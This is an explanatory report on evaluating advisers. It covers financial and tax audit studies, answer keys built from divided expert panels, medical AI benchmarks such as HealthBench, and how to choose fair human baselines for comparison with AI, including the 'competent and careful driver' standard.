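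Bhattacharya and colleagues think commissions and stereotypes together produced the gap. Advisers earn more from clients who trade individual shares, but a client who recognises bad advice may leave. If planners assume that women know less about finance, they may think they are less likely to lose a female client by advising her badly. Planners were especially likely to give poor advice to women who seemed confident or willing to take risks, or who planned to stay in Hong Kong. The researchers doubt that prejudice alone explains the gap, because they would expect it to produce a gap at securities firms too. That argument assumes that advisers at both kinds of firm are equally prejudiced.

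The choice of standard also affects which firms look better. Planners recommended mutual funds, which pool many investors' money, in 37% of visits, compared with 6% at securities firms. A mutual fund counts as diversified even if its fees are high, so a study that penalised high fees, as the Boston study did, might have found less difference between planners and securities firms. Bhattacharya and colleagues could not score advice by whether it favoured cheap index funds, because only three funds in Hong Kong tracked the broad market.

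### The client's traits and the adviser's habits

Studies that send actors to a first meeting can record what advisers say, but not what real clients end up owning. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) examined the accounts of about 800,000 Canadian clients and more than 10,000 advisers. It calculated the percentage of each client's portfolio in risky assets, mainly company shares, and tested how well this could be predicted from the client's traits, such as age, income, financial knowledge and stated tolerance for risk, and from the adviser's identity.

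Using client traits to predict each client's share of risky assets reduced the mean squared error by 12%, compared with guessing the average for everyone. Knowing only who the adviser was reduced it by 22%, and using both reduced it by 30%. Advisers did respond to clients' risk tolerance, since the least tolerant held 40% in risky assets and the most tolerant held 80%. But clients with similar traits still had very different portfolios.

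Foerster and colleagues also ranked advisers by how much risk their clients took. An adviser at the 75th percentile put 20 percentage points more of clients' money into risky assets than one at the 25th. For a client with $100,000, that is $20,000 more in shares. This is level noise, as when one umpire consistently calls more strikes than another.

Part of the pattern could arise because cautious people choose cautious advisers. To test this, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or resigned. Those clients' portfolios moved away from the old adviser's usual mix and towards the new adviser's, so the risk a client takes, including their exposure to a stock market crash, depends partly on which adviser they happen to have. The result doesn't show which adviser was right, and both portfolios might count as suitable.

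The average advised portfolio cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than a life-cycle fund, a ready-made fund that reduces risk as the investor approaches retirement. Advisers did little to tailor portfolios, so tailoring hardly justifies the extra cost. They may earn their fees in other ways, such as persuading nervous savers to invest at all. In an earlier draft, Foerster and colleagues (2014) estimated that having an adviser raised some households' share of risky assets by 30 percentage points. If shares earn 6% a year more than safe assets, this adds 1.8 percentage points to the expected annual return. But they estimated the extra fees at 1.7% a year, so the client would take on more risk for almost no extra return.

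### Advisers who follow their own advice

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that many advisers make the same mistakes with their own money as with their clients', which suggests that conflict of interest does not fully explain expensive advice. They used records from 1999 to 2013 at two Canadian firms with more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. Most of the advisers kept their personal investments at their firm, so the researchers could compare these with their clients' investments.

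Advisers and their clients both traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Advisers' own funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, and their clients' funds charged 2.35%. After costs, both groups earned about 3% a year less than comparable investments that tracked the market.

Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely believe in active funds, despite the evidence against these funds. Advisers kept buying expensive funds for themselves after they left the industry, when doing so could no longer help persuade clients to buy them.

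The Boston audit could not separate sincere advisers from self-interested ones, because both would urge a client to leave index funds. The difference matters for regulation. Australia and the United Kingdom banned commissions, and the US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicts of interest would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. If advisers already put their own savings into the funds they recommend, changing how they are paid may raise returns by less than the Council estimated.

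Conflicts of interest may still matter. In a draft of the study, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2018) warned that some advisers may respond strongly to commissions, and that the two firms may not represent other firms or countries. Firms elsewhere may also profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. Sincere mistakes about investing would not explain why planners in Hong Kong gave men better advice than they gave women.

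### Tax returns

Tax preparers' work can be checked against a correct answer. For *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as taxpayers at 19 randomly selected offices of tax preparation chains in one metropolitan area. Some played a waitress who had two children, only one of whom lived with her, and who received cash tips her employer had not reported. Others played a married mechanic whose family had income from side jobs. GAO worked out the correct refunds with help from tax experts.

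Only 2 of the 19 preparers calculated the right refund, counting one that was $1 out because of rounding. Because GAO published every result, it is possible to calculate the bias and the noise:

| | Correct refund | Preparers' errors | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitress | $3,804 | −$52, $1, $17, $654 (four times), $3,718 (three times) | $1,374 | $1,559 |
| Mechanic | $2,351 | $0, $45 (twice), $100 (twice), $2,677, $3,208, $3,248, $3,281 | $1,412 | $1,523 |

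The errors tended to make refunds too large, so a client could later have to repay the excess and face a penalty. The fee was no guide to accuracy. Preparers charged between $160 and $408 for the waitress's return, and the correct one cost $260.

A second opinion would not have helped much either. Among the 45 possible pairs of the ten waitress returns, 9 pairs showed the same refund, and it was wrong every time. Four preparers had left out the cash tips, and three others had also claimed a tax credit for the child who lived elsewhere.

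Some of these errors were probably deliberate. Twelve of the 19 preparers left out side income, though the investigators had mentioned it. Two of those preparers first showed the mechanic how much larger the refund would be without the side income.

GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2006), an earlier test, found much the same. Again, only 2 of 19 refunds were right, and both of those returns contained other mistakes. Twelve were too large, by a total of $12,169, and five were too small, by a total of $3,465. One preparer missed property tax deductions worth about $4,000.

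Even here, the reference answers involved some judgment. In 2006, GAO and staff from two congressional committees completed the returns and agreed on the answers. One of the committees cautioned that preparers might reasonably reach different answers on some points. That could explain a few of the small differences, but it is unlikely to explain claiming a credit for a child who lived with her grandmother all year.

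The two tests covered only 38 visits, all to chains, and GAO warns against generalising from them. GAO also used broader evidence from audits by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. It estimated that 60% of professionally prepared returns for 2006 to 2009 contained an error that changed the tax due or the refund, compared with 50% of self-prepared returns. Preparers may not be the cause of the higher error rate, because people with complicated taxes are more likely to hire one and some clients withhold information.

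Testing tax preparers may improve their work. Oregon requires them to pass an exam, and in 2001 data the odds that a preparer's return was accurate were 72% higher there than for comparable returns in the rest of the country. But California, which required training without a general exam, did worse than the rest of the country, so requiring training alone may not be enough.

### Giving an AI the same cases

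These studies did not include AI advisers, but researchers could reuse their cases. For the waitress and the mechanic, the human baseline would be 2 correct refunds in 19 visits. The AI would need to apply 2013 tax law, and the testers would need to score its refund the same way.

They would also need to make the AI ask for information. In GAO's 2006 test, an investigator played a shop worker with a child who lived elsewhere, which she revealed only if the preparer asked. Three of the ten preparers asked for the children's names and dates of birth but never asked where they lived, and only one asked all the required questions. An AI given all the facts in a written case would have an easier task than those preparers did.

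For investment advice, testers could give an AI the four Boston portfolios and count how often it recommends active funds or tells a client to abandon index funds. They could also repeat each conversation with only the client's gender changed. A chatbot that earns no commission would have one less reason to recommend expensive funds, but it could still have learned the mistaken beliefs that Linnainmaa and colleagues found among advisers.

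## How can an adviser be scored when the experts behind the answer key disagree?

Researchers can calculate the correct refund for a tax return, but they can check answers to many medical questions only against what other doctors would say. They therefore often ask several experts about each case and count the most common answer as correct. This majority label is the same whether the panel voted 5–0 or 3–2, yet after a close vote a competent adviser may well agree with the minority and be marked wrong.

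### Why a divided panel limits scores

*The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a divided panel should lower scores. Suppose a share p of experts would choose the majority answer to a case. Another expert with similar training who answers independently also has a probability p of choosing it, so that expert's expected accuracy on a test of such cases is p. If the panel splits 3–2 on every case, a new expert should score about 60%.

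Luck moves the score on any one test up or down. Each case works like a toss of a weighted coin, so the chance of matching the majority on at least r of N cases is

P(score ≥ r) = Σ (from k = r to N) C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of N.

| Share choosing the majority answer (p) | Chance of at least 80 out of 100 | Chance of at least 8 out of 10 |
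|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as guessing) | 0.0000000006 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.00002 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | Over 0.99 | 0.93 |

Guessing yes or no at random scores 50% on average, however the panel is split. Experts beat that by 40 points on cases where they match the answer key 90% of the time, but by only 10 points where they match it 60% of the time. A test with many closely split cases can make a poor adviser look almost as good as an expert.

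Rare findings make experts look worse still on precision, the share of an adviser's positive answers that the key also counts as positive. If a share m of the scans are positive, the expert correctly flags m × p of all scans and wrongly flags (1 − m) × (1 − p), so

expected precision = m × p / [m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)]

Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a tumour and an expert agrees with the panel nine times out of ten (p = 0.9). The expert flags 9 of the 10 tumours and 99 of the 990 clear X-rays, so only 9 of the 108 flags are right, a precision of 8%.

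The formula is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes experts disagree as often about healthy scans as about diseased ones. Most mammograms at later screenings in the English data were plainly normal, and two readers disagreed on only about 3% of all mammograms at those screenings. If the expert in the example agreed with the panel on 99% of the clear X-rays, the expert would raise about 10 false alarms instead of 99, and precision would be 48%.

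### Chest X-rays with a five-person panel

Elangovan and colleagues tested their reasoning on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists independently judged whether each X-ray showed various findings, and their majority vote became the answer key. Three other radiologists provided the human baseline. Averaged over the findings, those three matched the key 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% of the time when the five split 3–2, close to the predicted 60%.

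The researchers asked three AI models from 2025 the same yes-or-no questions. The table shows how two of them did on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1.

| Panel's vote | X-rays | Accuracy: radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 | F1: radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
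| 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The radiologists led the models by 26 percentage points where the panel was unanimous. Where it was split, they led by 5 to 7 points in accuracy, which could easily be chance with 50 X-rays. The models were slightly ahead on F1 in those split cases.

That F1 result has little to do with skill. The figures for the third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, show that it answered yes for all 50 split X-rays. It still got an F1 of 0.73, just above the radiologists' 0.72, because the majority had said yes for 58% of them.

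For an enlarged heart, the radiologists and Gemini 3 had nearly the same overall F1 scores, 0.68 and 0.66. On the 162 X-rays on which the experts were unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini scored 0.35. That gap exaggerates how much better the radiologists did, because only 6 of the 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Gemini found 4 of the 6 and raised 13 false alarms, so its accuracy was 91%, against 98% for the radiologists.

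A difference between advisers can still show up when the panel is split. For lung opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the radiologists beat Gemini 3 by 0.07 on unanimous X-rays and by 0.06 on split ones. All three models are about a year old, so these scores are a poor guide to how well AI reads X-rays today.

### The German mammograms

Elangovan and colleagues found what looks like the same pattern in a much larger dataset from the German breast screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) had collected the data for *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of how AI affects screening. The reanalysis used data from 201,079 women whose radiologists did not see the AI's result. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and when they disagreed, a later consensus decision served as a third vote.

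| Votes behind the key | Women | Accuracy: "another radiologist" | Accuracy: AI | F1: "another radiologist" | F1: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 185,245 | 100% | 58% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Two out of three | 15,834 | 67% | 42% | 0.48 | 0.39 |

This is much weaker evidence than the X-ray test because the researchers had no independent radiologist's reading to compare with the key. Instead, they picked one of the votes behind the key at random. That vote must match the key every time when all the votes agree, and two-thirds of the time when one in three dissents. The 100% and 67% would therefore have been the same however good or bad the radiologists were.

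A fairer method is to leave each expert out of the answer key in turn, so that no expert gets credit for agreeing with their own diagnosis. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared each of three dermatologists with the other two on 78 cases, and compared the AI with the same two.

The AI's scores are also misleading. It tagged 53.3% of these mammograms as normal, marked 1.6% as highly suspicious, and left the rest to the radiologists without a verdict. Its overall accuracy of 56% is possible only if the reanalysis counted every mammogram without a "normal" tag as suspicious. If the reanalysis had counted only the 1.6% marked highly suspicious, the AI would have matched the answer key at least 93% of the time, mostly because nearly all the women were healthy.

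The AI's score changes again when biopsy results are the answer key. About 9,000 of the women are positive in the radiologists' key, but only 1,202 had a cancer that the screening programme detected. The AI tagged 25 of those 1,202 (2%) as normal. The other 98% were among the women it held back for a closer look, who made up nearly half of everyone screened.

### When the majority is wrong

The value of p limits the expected score of an expert who resembles the panel, but some advisers can score higher. An AI that always predicted the majority's answer would score 100% however divided the panel was. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that beat the usual level of agreement between experts on one set of brain-wave recordings. A single team had labelled the recordings, so a model could learn to copy that team's judgment.

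Elangovan and colleagues argue that luck can explain some similar results. If an adviser has a 60% chance of matching the answer key on each case, about 97% of its scores on a 100-case test will fall between 50 and 70, so a 10-point lead means little. But luck is unlikely to explain a lead that persists over thousands of cases.

A key based on the majority also penalises an adviser who is better than the panel. Suppose five experts each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. Their majority will be right 68% of the time. An adviser who is always right would therefore score 68%, while a sixth expert like the other five would score 54%. The better adviser still scores higher, but the gap is 14 points instead of the 40-point difference in their actual accuracy.

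If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, a more accurate adviser can score lower than a less accurate one. If four in five experts misread a speck of dust on each of 10 scans, the majority label is wrong every time. A typical expert then scores 8 out of 10 against that label, and an adviser who never misreads the dust scores zero.

Experts seem to share mistakes. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of image-recognition network to classify skin lesions and found that all five failed on the same images far more often than chance would explain. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these hard images and 80 easy ones that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference labels (kappa) was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones. Their agreement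 with each other fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275.

On the hard images, the dermatologists agreed with each other somewhat but hardly at all with the reference labels. Either they were making the same errors or some of the labels were wrong. The contrast between hard and easy images is larger than it would be in a clinic, because Cino and colleagues compared the images that were hardest for AI with some of the easiest. Poor image quality explains part of the contrast, since the dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or similar problems.

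Elangovan and colleagues' formulas also treat experts as interchangeable, but individual radiologists differ. On the X-rays where the panel split over an enlarged heart, the sensitivities of the three baseline radiologists had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with about 6 from chance alone. Their accuracy varied by only 3 points, so they probably used different thresholds for calling a heart enlarged.

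### Separating easy cases from contested ones

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of panel agreement, especially when overall scores fall below 80%. Rikhye and colleagues did this for skin conditions in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024). They counted an answer as right if any of an adviser's top three diagnoses matched the key.

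| Panel of three | First dataset: AI | First dataset: dermatologists | Second dataset: AI | Second dataset: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 82% | 92% | 72% | 95% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% | 76% | 87% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

In the first dataset, the dermatologists' lead disappeared when just one panel member dissented. In the second, it shrank but was still 11 points when all three disagreed, although the margins of error overlap. The AI is old, but the results show how an overall score can hide where one adviser beats another.

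This approach needs a fairly large panel. Two people tossing coins would agree on half the cases, and five would be unanimous on about 6%. A unanimous vote from two readers is therefore much weaker evidence of an easy case than one from five. Patients also least need a second opinion on unanimous cases, and a good score on those cases can't show how an adviser handles difficult ones.

### Discussion and later outcomes

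Instead of voting, experts can discuss each disputed case until they agree, which is called adjudication. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic damage, first alone and then together to settle their disagreements. Measured against the final consensus, each specialist working alone had found 74 to 82% of the moderate or worse cases. Their majority vote had found 88%, so an answer key based on it would have mislabelled the rest.

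Discussion helps because one specialist may have seen something that the others missed. Krause and colleagues also compared the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists with the specialists' consensus. In 36% of the disagreements, the ophthalmologists had overlooked tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A mark in the image, such as one left by dust on the lens, caused another 20%.

The choice of answer key also changed how much an AI seemed to improve. When Krause and colleagues gave their AI sharper images, its area under the ROC curve for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when scored against the adjudicated label, but by less than 1% against the majority label.

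An adjudicated answer is still an opinion, and Elangovan and colleagues point out that a different adjudicator might choose a different one. The retina specialists refined the definitions of the grades as they went along, and said they had been more precise than doctors usually are. A doctor who follows ordinary practice could lose marks against such a key without making a mistake that matters.

An answer key based on later outcomes comes closer to the truth. In mammography, the simplest such key counts only the cancers that screening detected, so if an AI spots a cancer that the radiologists missed, it is scored as a false alarm. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography studies, found two that used this key and four that also counted cancers diagnosed in the following 12 or 24 months. Follow-up picks up cancers that the radiologists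 missed, but some of the cancers it adds may have been invisible, or not yet there, at the time of the scan.

Scoring advice against outcomes has other limits. Even a biopsy result can depend on which pathologist reads it. A treatment outcome shows what happened to a patient under one option, but not what would have happened under another.

### Giving credit for minority answers

An answer key can also record the experts' disagreement instead of resolving it. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends scoring an AI against the probability of each label. If three of five experts call a scan positive, the scan counts as 60% positive.

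Medical schools have long used a similar idea in script concordance tests. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes how to construct them. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. The candidate rates how the fact changes the case for that option, from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger). *Script Concordance Test in Pharmacology* explains that the credit for each answer depends on how many members of the expert panel chose it.

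Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia and then learns that the chest X-ray is clear. Six of ten experts answer −1, three answer −2 and one answers 0. In the usual scoring, −1 earns a full point, −2 earns half a point because half as many experts chose it, and 0 earns a sixth of a point. A new expert who chose each answer as often as the panel did would average 0.77 points, compared with 0.60 if only the majority answer earned credit.

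*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, by McCoy and colleagues, assembled 750 such questions into a benchmark and compared AI models with 1,070 medical students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior physicians. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not match senior trainees or senior physicians. They chose extreme answers too often and failed to recognise when a new fact should make no difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

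The scores also depend on who sits on the panel. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* marked the tests of 985 French students with three answer keys. With panels of 20, the median score was 69.1 against trainee doctors, 67.1 against less experienced physicians and 65.4 against experienced ones. Candidates can also exploit the scoring. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that answering 0 to every question raised scores artificially.

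A more basic problem is that a popular answer can be wrong. If three of ten experts make the same dangerous mistake, a candidate who repeats it still earns credit. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used the answers of 13 geriatricians as its key, acknowledges that its scores measure agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard.

### Rating each option by the harm it could do

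*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a single best answer. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm.

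An adviser loses marks for omitting an option rated 7 or higher, or for recommending one rated 3 or lower. Options in between carry no penalty, because the experts consider them uncertain. The raters can also mark options as equivalent, so that an adviser who recommends one suitable antibiotic isn't penalised for leaving out another. The most extreme ratings count as severe harm only if all three physicians agree; otherwise the harm drops to a lower category.

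On this measure, individual AI models gave advice that could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Scoring only whether the AI's recommendations are correct would miss them.

The three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of options. This looks much better than the agreement in the X-ray or skin studies, but it excludes the options that the experts considered uncertain. Requiring unanimity also favors the AI when the raters disagree about how dangerous an error is.

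Wu and colleagues acknowledge that harm ratings are subjective and that most of their raters worked at academic hospitals. Their automated grader was also strict, and often marked an action as omitted when an AI had implied it but not spelled it out. The method could still be useful outside medicine. A panel of financial experts could probably agree on several portfolios that would harm a client, even if they never agreed on the best one.

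### How far physicians agree when they grade AI answers

Many tests now ask physicians to judge an AI's written answer against a list of criteria. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). A typical criterion might be whether the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care.

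*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Nearly all cases had only two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance, so this rate of disagreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

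Differences in physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 82% was specific to the case. No physician graded the same answer twice, so that 82% cannot be split into lasting differences of opinion and inconsistency.

Missing information made disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% both where there was no uncertainty and where the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Test designers could therefore prevent some disagreement by writing fuller cases, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

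Physicians wrote, reviewed and adjudicated the criteria for each of the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench that uses clinicians' own conversations with AI. This can settle what a good answer should contain, but two physicians may still disagree about whether a particular answer contains it. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same 911 items with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for the same AI answer differed by an average of 0.235, where 1 is full marks.

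More detailed criteria can raise agreement, but mainly on factual matters. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians graded AI answers with an average kappa of 0.81. Their individual kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether the AI had applied the evidence properly.

Developers often use another AI as the grader because physicians' time is expensive. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that no off-the-shelf model agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with each other on all five sets of cases tested. Claude gave an average mark of 71% on one set where physicians gave 88%, and 82% on another where they gave 74%. The same advice can therefore score 17 points lower or 8 points higher when Claude grades it instead of physicians.

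## Which people, working under what conditions, make a fair baseline?

Even with a sound answer key, an AI's score means little without a human score to compare it with. "Better than doctors" could mean better than a family doctor with ten minutes per patient or better than a professor with a free afternoon and a library. Researchers have to choose whom to test and under what conditions, and either choice can change whether the same AI outscores the people it is compared with.

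### Which people to test

Suppose a chatbot correctly diagnoses 75% of a set of skin conditions. The human scores in this table are invented as well.

| Human baseline | Score | What a comparison with the chatbot would show |
|---|---|---|
| Average family doctor | 70% | Whether patients would get more correct diagnoses if the chatbot replaced family doctors |
| Weakest family doctor who is still competent | 60% | Whether the chatbot meets the minimum expected of a family doctor |
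| Average dermatologist | 85% | Whether a family doctor should still refer patients to a specialist |
| Best dermatologist | 92% | Whether any person can still do better |
| Panel of three dermatologists | 90% | Whether the chatbot could replace a case conference |
| Whoever the patient would otherwise ask | 50% for a pharmacist, 85% for a dermatologist | Whether this patient should ask the chatbot |

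An average of human accuracy can count each practitioner once or each client once. If one doctor sees 10 patients a day and diagnoses 90% of them correctly, and another sees 40 and diagnoses 60% correctly, the average doctor scores 75%, but only 66% of their patients get a correct diagnosis. The 66% is the better guide to what patients would gain or lose by switching to an AI.

The best performer's score is partly due to luck. If 20 equally skilled doctors each have a 70% chance of being right on any case, the highest score among them on a 100-case test will typically be 78 or 79%. To find out how good the top scorer is, researchers must test that doctor again on new cases.

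A panel is a fair baseline where patients already get one. Two readers examine every mammogram in England, so an AI that replaced both should be compared with the pair. Most patients see one doctor at a time, so comparing AI with a panel holds it to a higher standard than the care they would otherwise get.

### The competent doctor in negligence law

To decide whether a doctor's care was good enough, American courts traditionally asked whether the doctor had followed customary practice. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, now defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in similar circumstances. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* explains that a jury may sometimes reject a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards. States can choose whether to adopt the new definition,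 but many had already abandoned the custom test and others ignored it in practice (Peters, 2024).

An AI could match the typical practitioner and still give bad advice, because common practice is sometimes wrong. Most of the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey, for example, would have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia after a negative X-ray.

Epocrates' *Malpractice* notes that physicians with below-median skill may still be competent. Otherwise, half the profession would be negligent. The legal standard also compares doctors with similar providers. According to the Legal Services Commission of South Australia, a patient who has a general practitioner perform surgery cannot expect the skill of a specialist surgeon. A chatbot has no specialty, so researchers would have to decide which profession to compare it with.

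Evaluators could mix an AI's answers with doctors' answers and ask other doctors which ones a competent colleague might have given. The AI would meet the standard of a competent doctor if its share of unacceptable answers was no higher than that of doctors whom their peers consider competent. The law doesn't set a maximum acceptable error rate, because courts judge conduct one case at a time and a competent doctor can make an honest mistake.

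### The competent and careful driver

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, which the regulation words as "competent and careful". The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that this standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired.

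Suppose nine drivers each have one crash per million miles and the tenth, who drives drunk, has 11. Their average is two crashes per million miles, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A self-driving car that only matched the average would crash twice as often as a sober driver. A few very dangerous drivers can make the average much worse than the typical driver. In medicine, a doctor can fall below the median of the profession and still be competent.

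The choice of standard affects how to interpret safety claims. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The UK government cites this as evidence that such cars are safer than the average driver, which is a weaker claim than being safer than a competent and careful one. In the example above, a car would need 50% fewer crashes than average just to match the nine sober drivers.

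Nobody has settled on a definition of a competent and careful driver. The UK government proposes to judge self-driving cars by behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority defines such a driver more concretely, as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let manufacturers use either a reference driver or a list of behaviours, provided they explain how they applied it. Medical researchers could copy the Dutch approach by recruiting doctors who qualify to examine trainees.

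A reference driver defined only by a formula needs checking against real drivers. An older UN regulation for cars that keep themselves in lane contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. In the first model, the driver takes 1.15 seconds to react when another car drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The regulation gives no sources for these numbers.

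Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, replayed 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in, replacing the human driver with each of two benchmark models. The first model braked later than the human in 27 cases and not at all in 4, and it crashed in 3. The second braked earlier than the human in 28 cases and never crashed. The researchers conclude that the first model is not competent and careful enough and that the second seems overly careful.

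The researchers' first conclusion is stronger than their second. The human drivers were ordinary volunteers, so a careful driver might well have braked earlier. The test also favoured the humans, because the researchers used only events in which the human had avoided a crash and excluded those involving distraction.

### How many people and how many cases

A small group of experts gives a very uncertain baseline. Suppose physicians' accuracy on a test varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for their average is

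margin = t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of physicians and t is a multiplier that is larger for small groups, because a few people also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With 6 physicians, t is 2.57 and the margin is about 10 points either way. With 20, t is 2.09 and the margin is about 5.

These margins cover only the choice of physicians. A different set of cases would also change the average, because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose the share of physicians who get a case right varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 points. The two sources of error then combine roughly as follows:

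| Physicians | Cases | Margin from the choice of physicians | Margin including the choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | ±10 | ±14 |
| 20 | 50 | ±5 | ±10 |
| 200 | 50 | ±1 | ±9 |
| 20 | 200 | ±5 | ±6 |

Once a study has 20 physicians, adding cases reduces the margin of error far more than adding physicians does. Using ten times as many physicians reduces it by only one point, while using four times as many cases reduces it by four points.

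Real baselines often include only a few people. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a study in which five physicians averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The margin of error is about 16 points, so the average for all similar physicians could plausibly be between 50% and 82%. An AI that scored 75% on the same test might be far better than such physicians or somewhat worse. The paper's own comparison with physicians used only 90 questions, to limit their workload. It presents the result as a rough guide to how hard the questions were, not as a test of who is better.

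Researchers can reduce each person's workload by dividing a long test among many people. For *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), 300 medical students split a 1,737-question test that AI models also took. Each question went to six randomly chosen students, so each student answered about 35 on average. The baseline is fairly precise, but it covers only senior students in one Chinese province who had completed their psychiatry course. Practising psychiatrists might do much better.

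The margins above assume that researchers drew the physicians at random, and no formula corrects for recruiting the wrong people. Most studies rely on volunteers, often from one hospital. Twenty colleagues who trained together provide less information than 20 independent doctors. In Haggenmüller and colleagues' study, the German hospitals differed widely in how often the expert panel changed the hospitals' diagnoses, so a baseline from one hospital would have been misleading for the others.

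### The same test for both sides

Giving the AI and the experts the same cases removes some of the uncertainty, because a hard set of cases lowers both scores, but it can't remove all of it if people and AI find different cases hard. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers and 20 AI models the same 960 questions about pictures. Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong even when they saw the question first and had unlimited time. Some models missed hundreds that most people got right.

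The study was designed mainly to measure how much viewing conditions change human scores. The volunteers saw each picture for either 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked. They read the question either both before and after the picture or only after it. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Time to look | Question only after the picture | Question also before the picture |
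|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 67% | 69% |
| No limit | 76% | 81% |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who had only a glimpse and did not know the question, but only 6 beat people who had read the question and could take their time. On one set of questions, scores in the best and worst conditions differed by 24 points.

No one would limit a radiologist to an 80-millisecond glimpse, so the 14-point overall gap exaggerates the problem for most expert baselines. The 5-point gain from reading the question first is more relevant, because a doctor who knows what a patient is worried about can look for it, and an AI normally gets the question and the picture together.

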